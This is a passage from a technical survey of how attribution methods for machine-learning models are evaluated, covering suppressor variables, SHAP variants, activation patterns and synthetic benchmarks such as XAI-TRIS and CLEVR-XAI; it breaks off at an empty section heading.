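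Both the argument and the activation pattern come from a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and others, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. It showed that a linear model may need to put a large weight on a measurement that has no relation to what it predicts. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the measurements, and the activation pattern describes how strongly the signal is present in each one. The result was a problem well beyond brain imaging, because many people consider linear models easy to interpret.

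### What other methods give the suppressor

The usual version of SHAP fills in the features it leaves out as if all the features were independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the result for a linear model, where $\mu_j$ is the mean of feature $j$:

$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$$

Both features have mean zero here, so SHAP assigns $x_1$ an attribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $-x_2$. For an input with $y=1$ and $n=2$, the features are 3 and 2, and their attributions are 3 and −2, which add up to the output of 1. The suppressor $x_2$ gets zero attribution only when the noise $n$ is exactly zero.

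A conditional version of SHAP takes the correlation into account. It needs the expected output for every set of known features. Before anything is known, this is 0. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves it at 0, knowing only that $x_1=3$ raises it to $\tanh(3/4)=0.64$, and knowing both raises it to 1. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can join gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.64-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.82,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.64)=0.18$$

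The suppressor's share is smaller but still not zero.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of the problem, in which the two sensors can have different noise levels and any degree of correlation. The table applies the main methods to the input above. Its values are calculated directly because the paper's printed formulas for Integrated Gradients and for the pattern's value on $x_1$ each contain a slip. Neither slip changes the conclusion about the suppressor.

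| Method | What it measures | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 10 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error after setting the feature's weight to zero | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| SHAP with independent features; Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | share of the output | 3 | −2 | 0.60 |
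| SHAP with conditional expectations | share of the output | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| M-plot | average output given this feature alone | 0.64 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Activation pattern | covariance with the output | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

LIME approximates the gradient here, up to a scale factor. Counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that alters the decision, also involve the suppressor, because the nearest point on the decision boundary to (3, 2) is (2.5, 2.5). FIRM, which measures how much the M-plot's average varies over the dataset, gives $x_2$ a score of zero. So do PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend activation patterns to neural networks, at least when the network is linear.

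The successful methods (the M-plot, FIRM and the activation pattern) all relate the suppressor $x_2$ to the output without holding $x_1$ fixed. When a method holds $x_1$ fixed, $x_2$ becomes informative because it reveals how much of $x_1$ is noise. Wilming and colleagues attribute the methods' success to their use of the training data's statistics, but that can't be the whole explanation, since conditional SHAP uses the same correlations and still gives $x_2$ 0.18.

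### The same problem in 64 pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) created this problem in 8 × 8 pixel images in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Each image is a weighted sum of a signal that depends on the label, a distractor of random strength, and correlated noise over all the pixels. The signal occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor occupies the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can therefore use the upper right corner, which has no relation to the label, to subtract the distractor from the upper left corner.

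They generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. There was no signal at the lowest strength, and the classifiers were almost perfect at the highest. The mask contained every pixel with any signal. They scored absolute attributions by AUC and by precision at a threshold high enough that at least 90% of the unrelated pixels fell below it. Missed pixels hardly lower the precision score.

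Without a signal, every method scored at chance. At the highest signal strength, activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly, LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6, and SHAP and LRP were in between. LRP and the permutation methods gave more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor. When the researchers removed the lower left part of the signal, which forced the classifiers to rely more on the suppressor, the methods did worse.

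The near-perfect scores confirm the algebra but aren't independent evidence for the activation pattern, because the pattern estimates where the signal is present, which is also what the mask marks. The signal also never moves, so a method that outputs its average location does well on this test but might do badly if the position varied. PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, even though that map barely resembled the image.

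### Whether a suppressor should count as important

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, hold that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. They base this on how people use attribution maps. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but a blood marker for it has a different normal level in each sex. A good model subtracts that difference, so it gives sex a weight. A doctor who sees this in the map may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, while one who knows that it doesn't may reject a sound model.

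Haufe and colleagues also question whether the model uses a suppressor at all. If someone switches on a machine near the two sensors and the noise increases, both readings shift by the same amount and the output $x_1-x_2$ stays the same. The output is statistically independent of $x_2$ because the weight on $x_2$ cancels the noise.

The opposing view concerns a different change, to $x_2$ alone. If the second sensor breaks and always reads zero, the model's output becomes $y+n$, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 69%. An engineer has to know this to decide which sensors need a backup. A map that gives $x_2$ no attribution is wrong under the model-based definition.

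Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent version of SHAP than with the conditional one. The test favours the independent version by design, since that version's value for feature $j$ in a linear model, $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, is exactly how much the score falls when the feature is set to its mean. But the test does suit a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

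Another experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than the independent version did. The model had picked a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional SHAP spread the credit to others that the model had ignored. This is useful for choosing genes to test in a laboratory, but misleading about which genes the model uses. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index in a model of mortality that didn't include it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that other researchers recommend the independent version for almost all purposes, and advises authors to state which version they compute.

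Neither version has the statistical association property, as the 0.18 for the suppressor shows. The activation pattern has it in this example, but can highlight features the model does not use. If we add a third sensor that records the label without noise, $x_3=y$, the models $x_1-x_2$ and $x_3$ always give the same output. They therefore have the same activation pattern, (1, 0, 1), although the first does not use $x_3$ and the second does not use $x_1$. Their gradients, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), differ. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by keeping only the features that are both associated with the label and highlighted by a conventional method. With the gradient as the conventional method, this keeps $x_1$ for the first model and $x_3$ for the second.

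The dispute also covers tests of faithfulness. Deleting $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so a deletion test favours maps that highlight it, and Wilming and colleagues conclude that such tests share the fault of the methods they are meant to check. Retraining after the deletion, as in ROAR, doesn't change this, because even the best model without $x_2$ is right only 69% of the time. But the loss of accuracy is real, so the criticism holds only if the map is supposed to show which features are related to the label, rather than which features the model needs.

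Under either definition, tests that change $x_2$ alone also create out-of-distribution inputs. In the example's original data, $x_1-x_2$ is always +1 or −1, but shuffling one of the features produces other values.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses, depending on what the user wants to know. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs a list of every input the model uses. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex also needs to know whether the model exploits that information or removes its influence, and the weight alone can't show which.

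### Features that matter only together

Requiring important features to be associated with the label also has a counterexample. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let the label be their product, $y=u_1u_2$. Each coin alone is unrelated to the label, but together they determine it. Under the statistical association property, neither coin could be important, so a model that predicts the label perfectly would have no important features.

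In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) use a similar coin example to compare formal definitions of an irrelevant feature. The table applies their main definitions to the two sensors and to a coin.

| A feature is irrelevant if... | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (suppressor) | One of the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| changing it alone never changes the model's output | relevant | relevant | relevant |
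| it is independent of the label | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| it is independent of the label once the other features are known | relevant | relevant | relevant |
| the best possible model does equally well without it | relevant | relevant | relevant |
| setting it to a chosen value doesn't change the distribution of the label | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The suppressor and the coin have identical entries, so each of these definitions either includes both or excludes both. Even $x_1$ fails the causal definition in the last row, because the sensor reading is an effect of the label and changing it doesn't change the label. Raskutti and colleagues don't consider any definition universally correct. They advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods target the same definition, which is a problem for any ranking based on a single mask.

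In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) use knowledge of cause and effect to separate the two cases. Their example is a blood glucose test for diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose. Ordinary Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the breakfast alone can explain a high reading. This is collider bias, an association between two independent causes that appears once their common effect is known.

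Their remedy is to set the other features by intervention, written "do", instead of observing them. The contribution of feature $X_j$ to a set $S$ of other features becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

If someone sets $x_1$ by hand, it no longer depends on the label or the noise, so learning $x_2$ adds nothing and the suppressor gets 0. Setting $x_2$ by hand reveals nothing about the noise in $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 0.64, the same as when it is the only known feature. Setting one coin by hand leaves the other as informative as before, and each coin gets half of $y$. The method needs a causal diagram of the data, which the designer of a synthetic dataset has but most users don't. The formula also uses the label instead of the model's output, so it explains the data rather than a particular model.

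In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduce PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation to the model near one input, as LIME does, and then computes that approximation's activation pattern from nearby data. They tested it on a problem that combines an interaction with a suppressor. The features are $s_1+d$, $s_2-d$ and the suppressor $d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The gradient for the third feature is proportional to $s_1-s_2$, but PatternLocal's formula assigns that feature zero.

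The derivation assumes that the covariances of the whole dataset also hold near the input, which is reasonable for a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the features vary almost independently, and the pattern turns back into the gradient. The width of the neighbourhood therefore affects how well the method removes suppressors.

### Exact Shapley values as the right answer

Evaluators can also avoid using a mask by choosing one definition of importance and computing it exactly. For the two sensors, this meant computing the expected output for each of four sets of known features. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, do the same for larger synthetic tables. They draw the features from a known distribution, such as a multivariate normal, so they can calculate the distribution of the missing features given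 the known ones. They train a model, compute its Shapley values, and score each attribution method by the correlation between its attributions and these values.

One test used a neural network and features with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR, a method that estimates conditional Shapley values, scored 0.93, ordinary SHAP 0.81, LIME 0.71 and random attributions 0.00. Another method, breakDown, scored lowest, at −0.13, but came first on a test of whether adding features in order of importance has a steadily growing effect on the output.

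These reference values describe the trained model, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that the model learned the intended rule. They also include the size and sign of each contribution, which a yes-or-no mask lacks. But they don't settle the dispute over suppressors. The reference in this test was the conditional version, which is also what SHAPR estimates, so SHAPR's lead is expected. For the two sensors, the correct answer would be (0.82, 0.18) with conditional values and (3, −2) with independent ones, and the activation pattern's (1, 0) matches neither.

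The approach is practical only for small inputs, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Liu and colleagues used a simulated wine dataset with 11 features, which gives 2,048 sets. An image of 8 × 8 pixels has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets.

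## Networks trained on images with a planted shape

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for images, so most image benchmarks score attribution maps against the mask of a planted shape. Clark and colleagues used this design in XAI-TRIS to extend the study of suppressor variables from linear classifiers to neural networks. Unlike in the two-sensor example, nobody can work out by hand what such a network computes. A low score may therefore mean that the map is wrong or that the network uses something besides the shape.

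### Two shapes, three backgrounds, four tasks

The images are 64 × 64 pixels and greyscale. The planted shapes are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces of the game Tetris, in the form of a T or an L. Clark and colleagues blur a shape's edges slightly and mix it into a background at a fixed signal strength α:

$$x=\alpha\cdot\text{shape}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{background}$$

The background is white noise, in which every pixel is independent of the others, smoothed noise, or a photograph from ImageNet. There are four tasks:

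- **Linear.** The image has a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes and positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it. It changes how strongly the noise beneath it varies. The noise still averages zero, so no weighted sum of the pixels can separate the classes.
- **Moved and rotated.** A smaller T or L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
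- **XOR.** Every image has both shapes in fixed positions, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class the two match, and in the other they differ.

The XOR task has the same structure as the two coins whose product is the label, so strictly requiring each feature to be statistically associated with the label would leave the mask empty. Clark and colleagues also accept features that the designer tied to the label by construction, so their mask covers both shapes.

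In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask covers both positions even though each image has only one shape. A network can solve these tasks by checking the top left corner alone, since an empty corner means the image must contain the L. A faithful map of that network would highlight the empty corner, so the mask must include that corner for the map to be scored as correct. Before blurring, the two positions take up 12.5% of the image, while the small moving shape takes up 1.6%. Chance levels for mass accuracy therefore differ widely between tasks.

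Clark and colleagues smooth the noise to create suppressor variables. They pass white noise through a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which gives two pixels that are ten apart a correlation of about 0.78. A pixel just outside the shape therefore has almost the same noise as a nearby pixel inside it, but without the shape. A network can subtract one from the other, just as the perfect model subtracted the second sensor. The accuracies suggest that this happens. In the linear task, logistic regression reached 89.7% on white noise at α = 0.03, but 100% on smoothed noise with a weaker signal, α = 0.02.

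The four tasks and three backgrounds give twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. For the linear task, they also trained a logistic regression. They chose α so that the networks averaged at least 80% accuracy, then applied sixteen attribution methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and several approximations of Shapley values. The four controls were the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random noise and the image itself.

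### Edge filters and equally accurate networks

Scores varied so much between tasks and networks that Clark and colleagues decline to name a best method. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear and XOR tasks but worse when the shape moved. Permutation importance often had high mass accuracy for the CNN and low mass accuracy for the MLP. LIME did badly throughout, although it improved on a smaller version of the benchmark with 8 × 8 images.

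LIME's failure also matters for another planted-shape dataset. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) made images whose label depends on how many circles, squares and crosses they contain, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 in the regression versions. To check that these weights correctly explained a trained network, they compared the weights with LIME's output. They chose LIME partly because more than 5,000 publications cite it. Because the dataset was validated against LIME, it can't provide independent evidence about LIME.

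In most of the XAI-TRIS settings, smoothed noise led to lower scores than white noise. The difference was clearest in the mass accuracy for moving shapes, and Clark and colleagues attribute it to suppressors. But the signal strength α also changed, from 0.575 to 0.375 for moving shapes and from 0.64 to 0.04 in the multiplicative task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. Gjølbye and colleagues later isolated it by holding α at 0.2 in the XOR task and gradually replacing the white noise with smoothed noise. Every method except their own, PatternLocal, did worse as the share of smoothed noise rose.

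The Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on two tasks, XOR and moving shapes, both on smoothed noise. Such noise has no sharp edges, so the filter responds to almost nothing but the outline of the shape. The result reflects poorly on the attribution methods, but the images also have a weakness, because a method could score well on them by tracing edges, whatever the network had learned.

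Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving shapes in particular. The networks needed a strong signal to solve this task, and the shapes are far more visible than most objects of interest in real images. By a rough calculation, a moving shape stands out from the white noise by around ten times the noise's standard deviation. In the linear task, the fixed shapes stand out from the smoothed noise by only about a tenth of its standard deviation.

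*Feature salience* (2026) tests the effect of visibility more directly, using images with no watermark, a translucent watermark linked to one class, or a translucent watermark unrelated to the class. The attribution methods behaved much like edge filters. They also gave the watermarks substantially less attribution when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers instead of large ones, a change that preserves the information in the image. The study concludes that how visible a structure is at test time affects attribution more than the associations the network has learned. If so, some methods may have succeeded in earlier tests because the informative regions were also conspicuous.

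Networks with nearly the same accuracy could also have very different maps. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, the MLP classified 99.5% of the test images correctly and the CNN 100%, but the CNN's maps scored much higher. The MLP did relatively better when the shapes stayed in place. Clark and colleagues warn that a user who picks a network for its accuracy may unknowingly get worse explanations. But under the model-based definition, the maps should differ if the networks solve the task differently. An MLP has to learn the shape separately at each position, and it may well rely more on the surrounding noise. The mask can't show whether attribution outside the shape is an error of the method or reflects pixels the network actually uses.

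The remaining caveats are that a network may use only part of a shape and that Clark and colleagues tested only one MLP and one CNN design. They also acknowledge that a benchmark like theirs could be so strict that someone rejects a method that is fit for its purpose.

### Attribution where the signal might have been

Moving the planted pattern can cause errors even without suppressors. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square patch of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

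The networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and hardly any predictions changed when Shah and colleagues set the null block to zero. This test gives better evidence than accuracy alone that a network relies on the planted region. But the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. They call it feature leakage when attribution also falls on places that hold the informative feature in other images.

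Five other methods leaked too: Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For one network, LRP sometimes highlighted only the null block, and it still highlighted that block when the digit's position was fixed.

A small example shows where the leak comes from. Take ten numbers that are all zero except for one of the first five, which equals the label, +1 or −1. The sum

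$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

is always right. Its gradient is 1 at all five positions for every input, so its mass accuracy is 0.2 if the mask covers only the number that carries the label. Shah and colleagues proved that a similar result holds for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under their assumptions, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient is equally large wherever the signal can occur and zero everywhere else. The networks they trained on the ten-number data behaved in the same way.

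In this example, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give the right map, because it multiplies the gradient by the input and the empty positions contain zeros. The null block in BlockMNIST contains a drawing, which is probably why the multiplication doesn't help there.

The gradient is still a correct derivative, since adding digit-like strokes to the null block could change the score. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a user who sees a bright null block would conclude that the block itself mattered to the prediction.

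Adversarial training, which exposes a network to small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, largely removed the leak. In the ten-number example, changing each of the first five numbers by 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75, enough to turn a correct +1 into −0.75. A network that withstands such changes can't just add up the five positions. It has to respond to the one large value and ignore small ones, so its gradient concentrates on the position that carries the label. The attribution method was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the network. Feature leakage may also have lowered the scores for moving shapes in XAI-TRIS, where a T or an L can appear almost anywhere.

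### Small shapes on crowded pictures

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, planted shapes on much busier backgrounds, crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. Their colour, size, rotation and position are random. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's. All classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training. Four networks reached about 99% test accuracy.

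Domeniconi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, because the background doesn't predict the class, any attribution to it is an error. A suppressor doesn't predict the class either, but a network can still use it. And a network can distinguish an empty circle from a filled one only from the pixels inside it, which in an empty circle are background.

They used the dataset mainly to test scores that need no mask. Average Drop dims each pixel according to the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that highlights the entire image gets the best possible result. ROAD removes the highest-scored pixels in one run and the lowest-scored in another, fills the gaps with values blended from the surrounding pixels, and compares the network's confidence between the two runs. Domeniconi and colleagues combined ROAD with measures of a map's compactness and stability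 into a new score, ARCC.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they tried a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two. It scored about as well as real attribution maps on Average Drop, but poorly on ROAD and ARCC. They then applied ten attribution methods to the planted shapes and measured how closely each score followed the maps' cosine similarity to the mask. ARCC followed it most closely and Average Drop least. On FunnyBirds, the dataset of computer-drawn birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

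The chance level for cosine similarity is the score of a uniform map, which is $\sqrt{K/N}$ when the mask covers $K$ of $N$ pixels. For a shape that covers 1% of the image, this is 0.1, ten times the chance level for mass accuracy.

### Lesions in brain scans and gendered words

Two follow-ups to XAI-TRIS, by overlapping teams, replaced the artificial backgrounds with real material. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, added artificial lesions to brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. They cut the lesions out of smoothed noise and sorted them by compactness:

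$$c=\frac{4\pi\cdot\text{area}}{\text{perimeter}^2}$$

A circle has a compactness of 1 and a square 0.79. Regular lesions have values above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. Each scan contains three to five lesions, either all regular or all irregular, and the network has to classify the scan as one or the other. The surrounding tissue can act as a suppressor, because it helps the network estimate what the scan would look like without the lesions.

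Oliveira and colleagues studied how pre-training, a network's earlier training on another task, affects its attribution maps. They used two versions of the same network, one pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on classifying brain scans by sex. They then retrained between one and all five groups of convolutional layers on the lesions. All but the least retrained networks exceeded 90% classification accuracy. Rank accuracy differed greatly between attribution methods, and it depended strongly on both the pre-training task and the number of retrained layers, even after correcting for differences in classification accuracy. The networks pre-trained on ImageNet classified the lesions more accurately, but those pre-trained on brain scans had better maps.

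Many of the maps missed some of the lesions. The method may not be at fault, because all the lesions in a scan are of the same kind and a network could classify the scan from just one.

*GECOBench* applies the same idea to text. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and writes each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, which the language model BERT has to tell apart. In the easier dataset, all gendered words change. In the harder one, only those that refer to the subject do, so "she" and "her" may become "he" and "his" while "aunt" stays the same. The model has to identify which gendered words refer to the subject.

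All the other words occur equally often in the three versions, so the name of a profession, for example, can't help with this task. If it receives attribution, BERT probably learned to associate professions with gender in pre-training. Mass accuracy rose as more layers were retrained, especially the embedding layers, which turn words into numbers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a change in what BERT relies on, rather than from more accurate attribution for the same model.

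### Methods designed to reduce false attribution

PatternLocal is the most direct response to these results. It converts a local linear approximation into an activation pattern. Gjølbye and colleagues compared it with eight attribution methods and edge filters on XAI-TRIS. With the MLP, it clearly did best in the XOR task and for moving shapes on white noise. For moving shapes on smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than the Sobel and Laplace filters, and sometimes did worse.

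Gjølbye and colleagues gave PatternLocal an advantage by tuning its four settings on validation images to minimise the EMD from the known masks. LIME had one setting to tune, and the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and the filters had none. Such tuning isn't possible for a network trained on ordinary photographs, which have no known masks. PatternLocal also needs representative training data in which corresponding features line up from image to image, as they do in brain scans but seldom in holiday photos.

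Its results were much weaker on the artificial lesions. The table gives scores for all attribution and for only the parts with a normalised importance above 0.9. It expresses EMD as a fraction of the longest distance in the image, and mass accuracy as one minus the error that Gjølbye and colleagues report.

| Method | EMD, all (lower is better) | Mass accuracy, all | EMD, above 0.9 (lower is better) | Mass accuracy, above 0.9 |
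|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Laplace filter | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Sobel filter | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

When all of the attribution was included, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME, including the edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the threshold more realistic, because people often look only at the most important regions. With the threshold, PatternLocal had the best EMD, but its mass accuracy was still below that of every gradient-based method. The scores of those methods varied widely, though. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation was 0.43, almost as large as the mean. PatternLocal and LIME also had to use superpixels,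 patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which can't follow the outline of a small lesion. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods fits most of the XAI-TRIS results but not these.

RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, is meant to reduce noise in detailed maps. Maps from a network's early layers are sharp but highlight many irrelevant edges. RefineCAM multiplies them pixel by pixel with the coarser maps from deeper layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. The multiplication can't restore a region that any one map misses. On ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on ARCC, a measure that Domeniconi and colleagues also designed, from 0.37 to 0.51 for one network but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for another. These scores don't come from a comparison with the planted shapes,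 so they don't directly show that RefineCAM reduces false attribution.

Comparisons would be easier to trust if every new method went through the same test. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype website for this purpose. Researchers upload the code of an attribution method, and the site runs it on standard datasets and places it on a leaderboard by rank accuracy, EMD and mass accuracy. At the time, the prototype had run only on XAI-TRIS, and the brain lesions and the 8 × 8 images with a distractor were due to follow. A shared leaderboard prevents researchers from choosing the datasets and scores that suit their method, but they can still tune the method beforehand because the code that generates the XAI-TRIS images and their masks is public.

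## Rendered scenes in which a question selects the relevant objects

An edge filter could score well on some XAI-TRIS tasks because the planted shape had almost the only sharp outline in the image. CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark for which Arras and colleagues devised mass accuracy and rank accuracy, removes this shortcut. Its images contain several objects, and a question determines which of them matter. If one question about a scene concerns a small cyan ball and the next concerns a large metal cube, the correct map changes even though the image is the same. An edge filter produces the same map for both questions, so it can't be right both times.

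*Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020) tested three attribution methods on simple questions. An extended version from 2021 added complex questions and covered eleven methods. *CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek, appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2022.

### From a question to a mask

The scenes come from the generator of CLEVR, a 2017 dataset for testing whether networks can reason about pictures. The generator places three to ten objects on a plain grey surface, each with one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. To get exact outlines, the researchers rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour. They made 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones.

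Every question is also a small program. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program selects the small objects, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, checks that exactly one remains, and looks up its material. The mask for a simple question covers only that object, which takes up an average of 428 pixels, or 2.6% of the 128 × 128 image that the network receives, so the chance level for mass accuracy is about 0.03. A map that gave every object an equal share of attribution, whatever the question, would score a little under 0.2.

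The network is a Relation Network, which uses the question to compare all pairs of positions in the image and picks one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored maps only for those correct answers.

### Eleven methods on simple questions

Some of the eleven methods are closely related. Excitation Backprop is LRP with one particular rule for passing relevance backwards. Deconvnet is an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image.

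Arras and colleagues scored each method against a mask of the target object and a mask of all the objects. Subtracting the first mass accuracy from the second gives the share of attribution that fell on the other objects rather than on the background.

| Method | On the target (mass accuracy) | On other objects | On the background | Rank accuracy for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
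| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
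| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Most methods do far better than a map that ignores the question, so their maps must reflect something about how the network answers the question. Grad-CAM does worse than such a map. Arras and colleagues attribute this to its averaging step, which gives each feature map a single weight. If a feature map responds to balls, that weight can't favour the ball in the question over the others. The network's last convolutional layer is also only a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell covers more of the image than a typical small object.

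Attribution to other objects can be correct. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may compare its size with that of its neighbours, and a faithful map could then highlight those neighbours.

### A grey or a black baseline

Integrated Gradients ranks third because of the choice of baseline. The method multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by $x_i-x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Arras and colleagues used a uniform grey, the average colour of the training images, which nearly matches the CLEVR background. The difference is therefore close to zero across the background, and so is the attribution, regardless of what the network does there. With a black baseline, every grey background pixel differs from the baseline, and small attributions add up over the 84% of the image that contains no object. Mass accuracy then falls from 0.71 to 0.27, which would put the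 method ninth.

The 0.03 on the background is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it. But the baseline is the same for every question, so it can't explain why most of the attribution falls on the right object. The baseline may also hide relevant pixels, because CLEVR has grey objects, and pixels that match the baseline get no attribution even if the answer depends on them.

The original Integrated Gradients paper used a black baseline. CLEVR's designers know which colour is uninformative, but a photograph of a street may have no such colour, a problem Osman and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient × Input has a similar weakness, since it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value and the grey background is not zero. Arras and colleagues expect that centring the pixel values on zero would have raised the method's score.

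### Large objects and confident answers

The scores also depend on how confidently the network answers the question. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers that the network gave a probability above 0.99999, the mass accuracy of LRP rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.75. They suggest that an uncertain network may rely on several objects, in which case a faithful map would be more diffuse.

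Target size affects some methods more than others. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, LRP scored 0.91, but the plain gradient rose from its average of 0.49 to 0.82, ahead of Integrated Gradients (0.80) and Guided Backpropagation (0.76). LRP's lead over the gradient shrank from 0.36 to 0.09. The gradient's low average therefore comes largely from small or partly hidden targets, and a benchmark with bigger objects would have ranked the methods differently. The score expected by chance is also higher for these large targets, at 0.06 or more, but that explains little of the gradient's gain.

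The maps for wrong answers show why the evaluators left them out. In one scene, the network answered "brown" for a yellow rubber ball. All eleven maps had a mass accuracy of 0.0, and the attribution pointed to a small brown cylinder. In another, the network answered "brown" for a small red ball, but LRP still put 88% of its attribution on the ball, so the network had apparently found the right object but got its colour wrong.

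### Four masks for one question

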